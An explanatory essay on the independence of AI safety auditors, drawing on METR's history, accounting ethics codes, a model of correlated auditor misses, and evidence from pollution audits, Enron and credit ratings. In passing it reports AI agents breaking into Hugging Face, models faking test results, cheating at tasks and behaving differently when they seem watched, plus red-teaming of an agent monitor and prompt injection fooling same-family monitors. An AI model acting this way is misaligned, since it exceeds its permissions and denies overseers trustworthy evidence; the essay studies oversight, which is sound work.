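# Independence of AI safety auditing and the separability of safety research from capabilities research

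## Who audits AI safety, and why the answer is disputed

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. These harms range from criminals using a system for cyberattacks to a system acting against its developers' intentions. Much of the work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies publish claims about the safety of their models, but outsiders can rarely check those claims from public information alone, so someone with inside access has to check them.

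The groups that audit AI safety often also do safety research, argue for it in public, or help write the rules they audit against. Critics doubt that such groups can be impartial. People also dispute what auditors should check, because researchers disagree about how far work that makes an AI system safer differs from work that makes it more capable.

### Findings, evaluations, audits and certificates

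In AI, the word "audit" refers to many different practices. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed the literature on one family of AI audits and noted that practices under that label often lack conditions that auditors in other fields take for granted, such as independent oversight. Some researchers avoid the word. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance", arguing that "audit" suggests punishment after something has gone wrong. News reports tend to conflate four things that are useful to separate.

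A research finding is a claim about how AI systems behave in general. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that the effects were small on average, but that the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The result shows that the effect exists in the models Transluce tested, under the conditions it set, but it is not a verdict on any product. It is still a reason for care with every kind of test, because a professional tester may see better behaviour than an ordinary user would.

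An evaluation tests what a particular AI system can do or tends to do, whoever runs it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI had agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Such a test can show what the model did or did not do in that setting during that week, but finding no dangerous ability in four days is only weak evidence that there is none. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results mean much outside the settings tested. He still saw some value in evaluations, and thought there is now fairly strong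 evidence that current systems are not pursuing a long-term goal when they cheat at a task.

In a third-party audit, an outside organisation that the developer does not control assesses the developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria. Unlike an evaluator, an auditor judges a claim and the evidence behind it, and may run no new tests. In October 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic gave the reviewers unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let them interview key employees. METR also used its own earlier estimates of how long a software task Anthropic's models could complete.

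In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the two upper levels are not yet technically feasible. They place METR's review at the lowest level, among the first audits to reach it, and hold that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. (Three of the paper's many authors work at METR.) A reader may therefore conclude that a competent outsider examined Anthropic's argument and some of its private evidence and gave an opinion, but still has to assume that Anthropic showed METR the things that mattered.

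A certificate is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system or organisation meets a standard. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, tests consumer products against safety requirements, and manufacturers pay for its certification because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, people may avoid products that lack a trusted mark. Certificates are useful because someone buying a toaster can rely on the mark without knowing anything about the test. But they also require more trust than the other three, because a buyer who sees only the mark can't look for flaws in the method, as the reader of a research paper can.

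A certificate is therefore about as reliable as the standard and the checking behind it. Davis and colleagues explain that aviation certification requires independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a set standard, and tests at the level where a fault would occur. A fault of the whole aircraft, for example, needs a test of the whole aircraft. Even this regime failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues partly blame regulators' deference to Boeing's certification of its own work. Auditing of frontier AI is much less developed. Krywko wrote in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit must contain. Without one, a safety certificate for a frontier model would have little to refer to.

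### The organisations that do the assessing

Developers' own teams test their models before release and usually know them best, but they work for a company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests, or to sign off early to meet a launch date.

Outside the AI companies, nonprofits such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce do much of the best-known auditing work, and commercial firms have begun to join them. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, The Straits Times). Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in other companies. According to NPR, neither firm addressed the possible conflict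 of interest in its press release.

Government bodies also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both examined models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and favor private auditors supervised by public bodies.

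Standards bodies mostly write criteria for others to apply. SAE, an engineering society, does this in aerospace. In AI, evaluators have begun to write their own rules. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what evaluators inside AI companies should insist on, such as full control over what they publish. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, which carries out assessments of this kind.

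Overlaps like this one are hard to avoid because the field is so small. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant with a background in nuclear power, said that anyone expert enough to do the work has probably encountered the people whose systems need assessing.

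### How research groups became assessors

METR's history shows how a safety research group can end up assessing companies. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 as a nonprofit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. It was small. By July 2022 the funder Open Philanthropy had given it a little over $260,000, according to the EA Forum page *Alignment Research Center*.

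ARC Evals, a team within ARC, began testing whether language models had dangerous abilities, and OpenAI let it examine a version of GPT-4 before release. These tests were known at the time to be limited. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage explaining that ARC would need to test the final version of the model, and do further training of its own on it, before it could reach a reliable judgment. The same post describes the early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", which falls well short of an audit. The companies had given the group free computing credits for its research.

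ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit named METR at the end of 2023. By then its work already went beyond testing. In September 2023 it had described responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and explained why it found them promising. Over the next year it commented on US government bodies' draft guidance for AI risk. It reviewed company documents in quick succession from late 2025 on, and published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. In September its president gave written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents.

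METR does research, designs tests, comments on official guidance, supports a particular kind of company policy and reviews the companies. Critics can cite this overlap, though it doesn't show that METR's reviews are wrong. For a long time there may have been nobody else to do them, because the people who could recognise dangerous behaviour were mostly those who had been worrying about it. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

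In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*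 (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which assesses AI models for safety risks, had some stake in that conclusion because it was already preparing to work inside AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Both companies have since signed agreements with evaluators, but many safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall far short of Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

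### Safety research and capabilities research

All of this assumes that an assessor can recognise safety. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, for example through a new training method that lets a model complete longer programming jobs. Safety research aims to make systems less likely to cause harm. In October 2026, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new weaknesses. If OpenAI fixes them, it will catch misbehaving agents more often without making any agent better at programming.

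Much work is harder to classify as either safety or capabilities research. Goodfire, one of the four organisations OpenAI has engaged, will study models during training to debug them and improve their alignment, and ITPro notes that the main audience for the results is OpenAI's own researchers. Suppose Goodfire finds a model learning to fake the results of its programming tests, and OpenAI removes the cause. The model is now more honest, and it is probably also a better programmer, because it has to write code that works. Researchers call this kind of by-product a capabilities externality. The repair could be classed as safety or capabilities work, and a company with a product to sell would have some reason to call it safety.

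These disputes are about who may audit, who writes the rules, and what counts as safety. The question of who may audit can't be settled separately from the question of what counts as safety. Suppose an auditor measures safety with a test on which more capable models nearly always score higher. The auditor will then report progress on safety when the developer has only made its models more capable. An auditor with no ties to the developer could make this mistake just as easily as one the developer pays. The people best placed to notice that a test is poor are often those who design such tests, and some of them have a reputation or a contract that depends on the test being good.

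## What independence means

An auditor is independent if ties to the company it audits don't sway its judgement. Nobody can check this directly. Outsiders can only see who pays the auditor, where its staff used to work, and whether it has reason to hope that the company will invite it back. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants therefore asks for both independence of mind and independence in appearance in its international code of ethics (IESBA, 2025).

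Independence of mind, which auditors also call independence in fact, means that the auditor reaches its conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. An auditor is independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed person, weighing the relevant facts, would be unlikely to conclude that the auditor had lost its objectivity. This person need not be an accountant but must know enough to follow the reasoning, and considers only what the auditor knew or should have known at the time.

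An auditor can be independent in fact without appearing independent, and vice versa. Suppose a reviewer's brother manages a team at the AI company she is reviewing, but she ignores this completely and reports what she finds. She is independent in fact, but few outsiders would think so. A colleague with no ties on paper may secretly want a job at the company and soften his report, so he has only the appearance of independence. If the first reviewer reports that the company's model is safe, readers have no way to tell whether her brother's job influenced her, so they have reason to hold it against her report, even though this may seem unfair.

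### Competence, access and neutrality

An independent auditor can still be of little use. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares auditing across nine industries and lists independence, resources, competence and access as separate characteristics of an auditor. In its scheme, a company's internal auditors know the product and already have access to it, but they serve private interests.

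The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, notes that outside evaluators can typically only send a model questions and read its answers. They can't examine its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or what happens inside it while it works. So even if an evaluator has no ties to the company and honestly reports that it found no dangerous behaviour, its report is weak evidence that there is none.

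Competence is separate from independence. A retired judge could have no ties to the AI industry and still be unable to tell a sound test from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues ask for both, and suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary skills subcontract or form consortia. Meeting both requirements is hard in such a small field.

An auditor can be independent without being neutral about AI. METR warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are more capable than people. An auditor can hold that view and still keep an open mind about whether a particular system is safe, just as a fire inspector who worries about fires can keep an open mind about a particular building. Conversely, a consulting firm with no opinion on AI risk isn't independent if it earns a third of its revenue from the company it audits.

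### Five threats

IESBA's code identifies five kinds of threat that can compromise an accountant. They apply fairly well to AI auditing, although one needs some adjustment.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest, most obviously the fee, could influence the auditor's judgement. Stein and colleagues write that auditors are lenient when the company they audit selects them, because they want it to select them again. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators should receive fair pay. Refusing a fee doesn't remove the interest entirely. METR uses significant amounts of free tokens, which are in effect credits for running the companies' models, and it would have much less to study if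 it lost them.

A self-review threat arises when an auditor has to judge or rely on its own work. METR did early work on the idea behind responsible scaling policies, which many developers have since adopted in some form. If METR later assesses whether such a policy protects anyone, it is partly assessing its own idea. METR also contributed to two standards for evaluations, STREAM and AEF-1, and SecureBio describes its own principles for assessing models as an expansion of AEF-1. Someone checking an evaluation against the field's standards may therefore be using standards that the evaluator helped write.

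Only the advocacy threat needs adjusting for AI. IESBA is concerned about an accountant promoting the position of a client or employer so far that objectivity suffers. An AI auditor who appeared in the audited company's advertising would fit this description well. In AI, though, the threat is more likely to come from a position that the auditor itself holds. An organisation that has spent years telling legislators that frontier models are dangerous would find it awkward to report that one of them isn't. An organisation that has publicly recommended the kind of safety policy the company uses might instead favour the company. The word "employer" could include a campaigning nonprofit that employs an evaluator, but IESBA probably didn't have that case in mind.

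Familiarity threatens independence because a long or close relationship can make an auditor too sympathetic to the company or too accepting of its work. An embedded evaluator, for example, may spend weeks socializing with the people whose work she is judging. Staff also move between AI companies, their funders and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between industry and auditing. The restriction on leaving for industry matters because an auditor who plans to apply for a job at the company has a reason to please it during the audit.

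Finally, intimidation occurs when actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. Because perceived pressure counts, nobody has to make a threat. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to private information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A small evaluator knows that the company can decline to sign the next contract. Standard terms would help reduce this pressure and make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.

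One arrangement can create several threats to independence. Free tokens are a benefit the evaluator wants, and the possibility of losing them puts pressure on it. When a threat is too serious, IESBA requires the accountant to remove its cause, use safeguards to reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. IESBA accepts that declining is sometimes the only option. That rule is difficult to apply to AI auditing because the next auditor may have much the same ties.

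### METR's reasonable-observer test

Accountants who follow the IESBA code use the same imagined outsider to decide whether a threat is too serious. A threat is acceptable if, on that outsider's view of the facts, the accountant probably still complies with the code's principles. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a similar procedure from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflicts of interest held by people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. They then imagine publishing all of it and ask whether a reasonable person with no affiliation to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR commits to mitigating conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

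It matters that the list includes what each person contributed, because the same personal tie can be harmless in one role and disqualifying in another. If a reviewer's husband works in the audited company's sales department, most readers would not mind her only checking the report's arithmetic, but many would object to her alone deciding whether the company's main safety argument held up.

A weakness of the test is that METR's own staff imagine the observer. Evaluators who work alongside former employees of AI companies may well imagine an observer who finds such ties normal. Publishing the list and seeing how people react would be a harder test. Even if the staff imagined the observer accurately, the test would only show how the assessment looks, and a team could pass it and still go easy on the company for reasons nobody wrote down.

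Bak-Coleman applies METR's question to evaluators' funders and career histories as well as to the staff on a single assessment. He asks readers to imagine that the AI companies were BP and Shell, and that charities tied to them had founded the inspection groups. In his view, nobody can declare their own independence or measure it in absolute terms, and it ultimately depends on whether a reasonable outsider would perceive it. The comparison works as an argument about appearance, since most people would probably trust those inspectors less, but it doesn't show that any evaluator has changed a finding. If independence were only a matter of perception, a persuasive blog post could make an evaluator less independent when nothing about the evaluator had changed.

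### Control, technology and evidence

IESBA and METR are both concerned with people and money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) argues that this is too narrow for AI agents, which are now audited and increasingly act as auditors. It proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

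| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, safeguards and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
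| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No shared component that learned from data, and a separate route to the data | Records from a protected computing environment, so that the provider can't fabricate them unnoticed |

Existing rules mostly deal with control. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that its definition of an independent auditor covers neither technology nor evidence. Even on the control axis, METR doesn't match any one grade. It takes no fee, which puts it above grade 2, but it lacks the enforceable right of access that grade 3 requires.

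An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because one failure is enough to spoil an audit. An auditor whom the company has captured will approve anything, an auditor with the same technology tends to miss the same faults, and altered records can support any conclusion. An audit gets a 0 if a regulator's auditor uses the audited company's own model to read logs that the audited system wrote about itself.

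Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how often different audits would reveal a fault that the company had missed. For the kinds of fault that each audit handles worst, an outside firm using the company's own family of model would reveal 8.9%, and an internal team using different technology would reveal 51.6%. They assumed, rather than measured, that the outside firm reports 90% of what it finds and the internal team 60%. They also assumed that a second reviewer catches about 10% of the missed faults if it comes from the same model family, and 86% if it has no shared technology.

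On these assumptions, the internal team would have to suppress about nine in ten of its findings before the outside firm did better. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on how candid internal teams are, but it does depend on how badly shared technology hurts detection, which nobody has measured for audits of agents. If different technology is assumed to be less valuable, the internal team's figure falls to 30.6%. The authors warn against quoting any of these numbers as expected detection rates.

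Good access also doesn't guarantee good evidence, because an auditor might see every file a company has and still be unable to tell whether someone had edited them. Even a record that nobody can alter may cover too little. A firm that applied the scheme to its own register of web addresses found 74 readings that had stopped exactly at its instrument's size limit, and such a reading can be authentic but cover only the first part of a file.

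### Why shared blind spots matter

The argument that shared technology matters rests on a short calculation. Suppose the company misses a fault with probability *a* and the auditor misses it with probability *b*. If the misses are statistically independent, both parties miss the fault with probability *ab*. If the misses tend to coincide, the probability that both miss it exceeds *ab* by an amount called the covariance.

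The covariance equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the standard deviations of the two misses. Since a miss either happens or doesn't, its standard deviation is √[*a*(1 − *a*)] for the company and √[*b*(1 − *b*)] for the auditor. So the general formula is:

P(both miss) = *ab* + ρ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

If two parties each miss a fault with probability 0.1, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. This is 0.01 if the misses are uncorrelated, 0.055 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.1 if it is 1.

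If a company misses 100 of 1,000 faults, an auditor who catches 90% of all faults may find many of those 100 or none. On average, an auditor whose misses are uncorrelated with the company's finds 90 of them, one with a correlation of 0.5 finds 45, and one with a perfect correlation finds none. All three have the same overall detection rate, so a company could truthfully advertise a 90% rate for an auditor that had never found anything the company didn't already know.

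Hiring more auditors of the same kind adds less information than hiring independent ones. If every pair among *n* auditors has correlation ρ, together they carry as much information as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, this number never exceeds two, however many auditors are hired. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that were worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure may not carry over to audits. The correlation between pairs also does not determine how often a whole panel fails. With the same figures, the share of faults that all nine miss could be 4.6%, or it could be below 1%, depending on whether there are some faults that every reviewer of that kind misses.

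With AI tools, a correlation could arise in at least two ways. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an AI agent will read, and text that hijacks the agent will tend to deceive a monitor from the same model family. Models also tend to rate text more highly when they would have written it themselves. A developer that uses one of its models to check another should probably assume that the correlation is substantial until it has measured it.

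The formula is only arithmetic, so it holds for human auditors too, but it is much harder to say what number to put in. A person shares no software with an AI model, and Ghanem and Al-Bander leave the human auditor's own ability to find faults out of their model. No one seems to have measured how much safety researchers from the same school of thought miss the same things. The nearest evidence is a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that people had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

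One explanation for shared blind spots is that some inputs are hard for everyone. If so, people who have never met can have the same blind spots, and using separate organisations may not be enough to avoid them. A common education may not be the cause, and replacing an auditor with someone from a different tradition wouldn't help much with faults that are hard for both traditions to find.

Someone from a different tradition may also be less skilled. The formula gives a rough idea of how much skill is worth giving up. If the company misses 10% of faults, an uncorrelated auditor who misses 55% of them does as well as an expert who misses 10% but has a correlation of 0.5 with the company. That is a surprisingly large difference in skill, but the comparison ignores false alarms, and a less skilled auditor might raise many more of them.

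It may be easier to make an assessment independent by changing its methods than by changing the people who do it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow. In a robustness assessment, they examine the developer's safety claims using different methods. A confirmatory assessment can catch careless work, but the assessor may miss the same problems that the developer's approach misses.

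### An unpaid auditor who agrees with the company

An auditor can take no money from a company, have never worked there and want nothing from it, yet still share all its assumptions about how AI systems go wrong. Suppose the auditor and the company both believe that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well in use. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, neither of them will think to check for this.

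None of the five threats applies to her. She is independent in fact, because no tie to the company sways her. She would probably also pass METR's test, because she has no conflict to write down, although a reader who knew how completely she agreed with the company might trust her report less. On the three axes, she scores highly for control and, being human, shares no technology with the model. IESBA warns accountants about groupthink and confirmation bias, but lists them as biases, separately from the five threats. Only the joint-miss formula directly captures the problem, because her correlation with the company is close to 1, which means she finds almost nothing that the company missed.

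An auditor may have no ties to a company but share its assumptions. It is more useful to say that she is independent and that her audit adds little than to redefine independence to exclude her. Every auditor shares some assumptions with the company being audited, so almost nobody would meet the new definition. The new definition would also suggest the wrong remedy, since she has no ties to cut.

By comparison, an auditor who is paid by the company but whose misses are uncorrelated with its own finds 90 of the 100 faults that the company missed. If commercial pressure leads him to drop half of them, he still reports 45, as many as an entirely honest auditor with a correlation of 0.5. This somewhat overstates his usefulness, because the findings he drops are likely to be the ones that the company least wants published. But readers can know about the fee and discount his report accordingly,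 whereas no auditor can disclose an assumption they don't know they are making.

METR is close to being an unpaid auditor, although it accepts tokens for using the models of companies it assesses. It also shares at least one large assumption with many of those companies, that measured capabilities should determine safeguards. METR helped develop this idea. If a model could become dangerous without any rise in measured capabilities, METR and the companies might both miss the danger. METR has more recently begun to study whether AI agents take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them, which should make it less likely that both would miss such a danger.

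## Evidence from other industries on auditors paid by those they audit

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. The effect of payment is hard to study without such a market for comparison, so they worked with a regulator in India to change the rules for half the factories in an experiment.

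### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state's pollution board. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so presumably many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

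The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
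- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. Towards the end, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% were within it in the repeat measurements. The 29-percentage-point gap consists of false reports of compliance. For particles in chimney gas, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking too good.

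Under the new rules, the gap shrank by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and didn't merely attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

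The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because all of them were introduced together. There were too few plants to test them separately, and some would probably fail alone. An auditor paid a higher flat fee could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately if nobody checked the readings, and checks would achieve less if plants could still choose next year's auditor for leniency. Two findings, neither from the randomisation, suggest that checking matters a good deal, perhaps as much as who pays. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their clients.

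Checking is also the hardest part to copy in AI. A second auditor can measure the same chimney and compare the readings. A second evaluator could also rerun a test for dangerous knowledge on the same model, which would catch an auditor who made up results. But AI auditors often have to judge whether a company's argument for safety holds up, and there is no measurement to check that judgement against. Random assignment, which some people have proposed for AI, also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, all doing one fairly routine job. The plants there cut their pollution because a regulator could shut them down. An honest report on an AI model might have much less effect if no one with comparable powers read it.

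### Bias that auditors don't notice

Auditors who believe their own lenient reports are harder to deal with than auditors who knowingly report readings they never took. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They call this process moral seduction.

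Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested a similar idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms judged five cases for which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

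The gap is modest, but it appeared even though the clients were hypothetical and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which must have put participants on their guard. A real client would probably influence an auditor more, though a real auditor can also be sued.

The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each with an adviser. Each adviser then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million, although they had all read the same documents. The advisers knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million,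 but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some advisers received a flat $9, some were paid more when their client gained more, and some hoped their client would reward them with future business. These differences had no significant effect on the advisers' private estimates. Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to one side biased the advisers more than money did. If so, an AI evaluator that refuses fees can still be biased by being accountable to the developer, and this may be the larger problem.

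That conclusion is tentative because the experiment had only 56 advisers, about 19 for each kind of pay, and could easily have missed a real effect. A few dollars are also a poor substitute for a contract that an organisation needs to survive. Unlike METR's reviewers, the advisers had the job of helping one side. The result applies more directly to an evaluator who helps a developer design its safeguards and later reviews them, whether or not the developer pays for the help or the review.

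In the third experiment every adviser received a flat fee, and the bias persisted. The researchers also varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Advisers who never met their client differed from the experts' figure by an average of $1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the sample was so small that the difference could be chance. Even the advisers who knew their clients best had only talked with them for a few minutes about things like home towns and hobbies, so the study provides little evidence about evaluators who spend weeks inside an AI company.

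Disclosure may not help much with this kind of bias. According to Martin's summary, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argues that investors can't accurately allow for a conflict of interest even when it is disclosed, and that disclosure could make the auditor more biased. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on METR's promise to disclose the conflicts it can't remove. Disclosure still has some value, because outsiders can't object to a conflict they don't know about.

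### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The auditors in the first experiment had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, so it risked losing two sources of income if it upset its client. Enron collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice and the firm shut down, although the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited and ended the profession's self-regulation.

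One scandal can't show that consulting fees corrupt audits, because the audit fee alone might have corrupted this one. But the case resembles Accenture's position fairly closely, since a damning evaluation of Anthropic's models could make it harder for Accenture to promote Anthropic's tools.

Andersen's collapse also counts against the idea that reputation keeps auditors honest, since the firm had a great deal to lose and failed anyway.

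### Credit ratings and the value of a reputation

The argument that reputation keeps auditors honest is still a serious one. An auditor's approval is worth paying for only if people believe it, so an auditor who is lenient with one client risks its income from all the others. Credit rating agencies are a good place to look for this effect because bond issuers pay for the ratings, while investors use them for free.

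Some of the evidence is favourable. Covitz and Harrison studied the two dominant credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), between 1997 and 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, accept that reputation can keep agencies in check but find that it may stop doing so when competition increases.

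Becker and Milbourn studied how the two incumbents' ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied a lot between industries, so they could compare industries while controlling for general trends. As Fitch's share of an industry grew, the incumbents' ratings rose. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after allowing for each company's finances. The effect on ratings of individual bonds was smaller, at about one bond in 17.

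The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn argue that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, which competition reduces. Slow feedback strengthens the temptation to inflate ratings, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature. Companies shopping for a lenient agency probably weren't the cause, since Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

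The study doesn't test whether payment by issuers biases ratings, because issuers were the main source of income for all three agencies throughout. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, come closer to testing this by comparing the ratings of an agency paid by issuers with those an agency paid by investors gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

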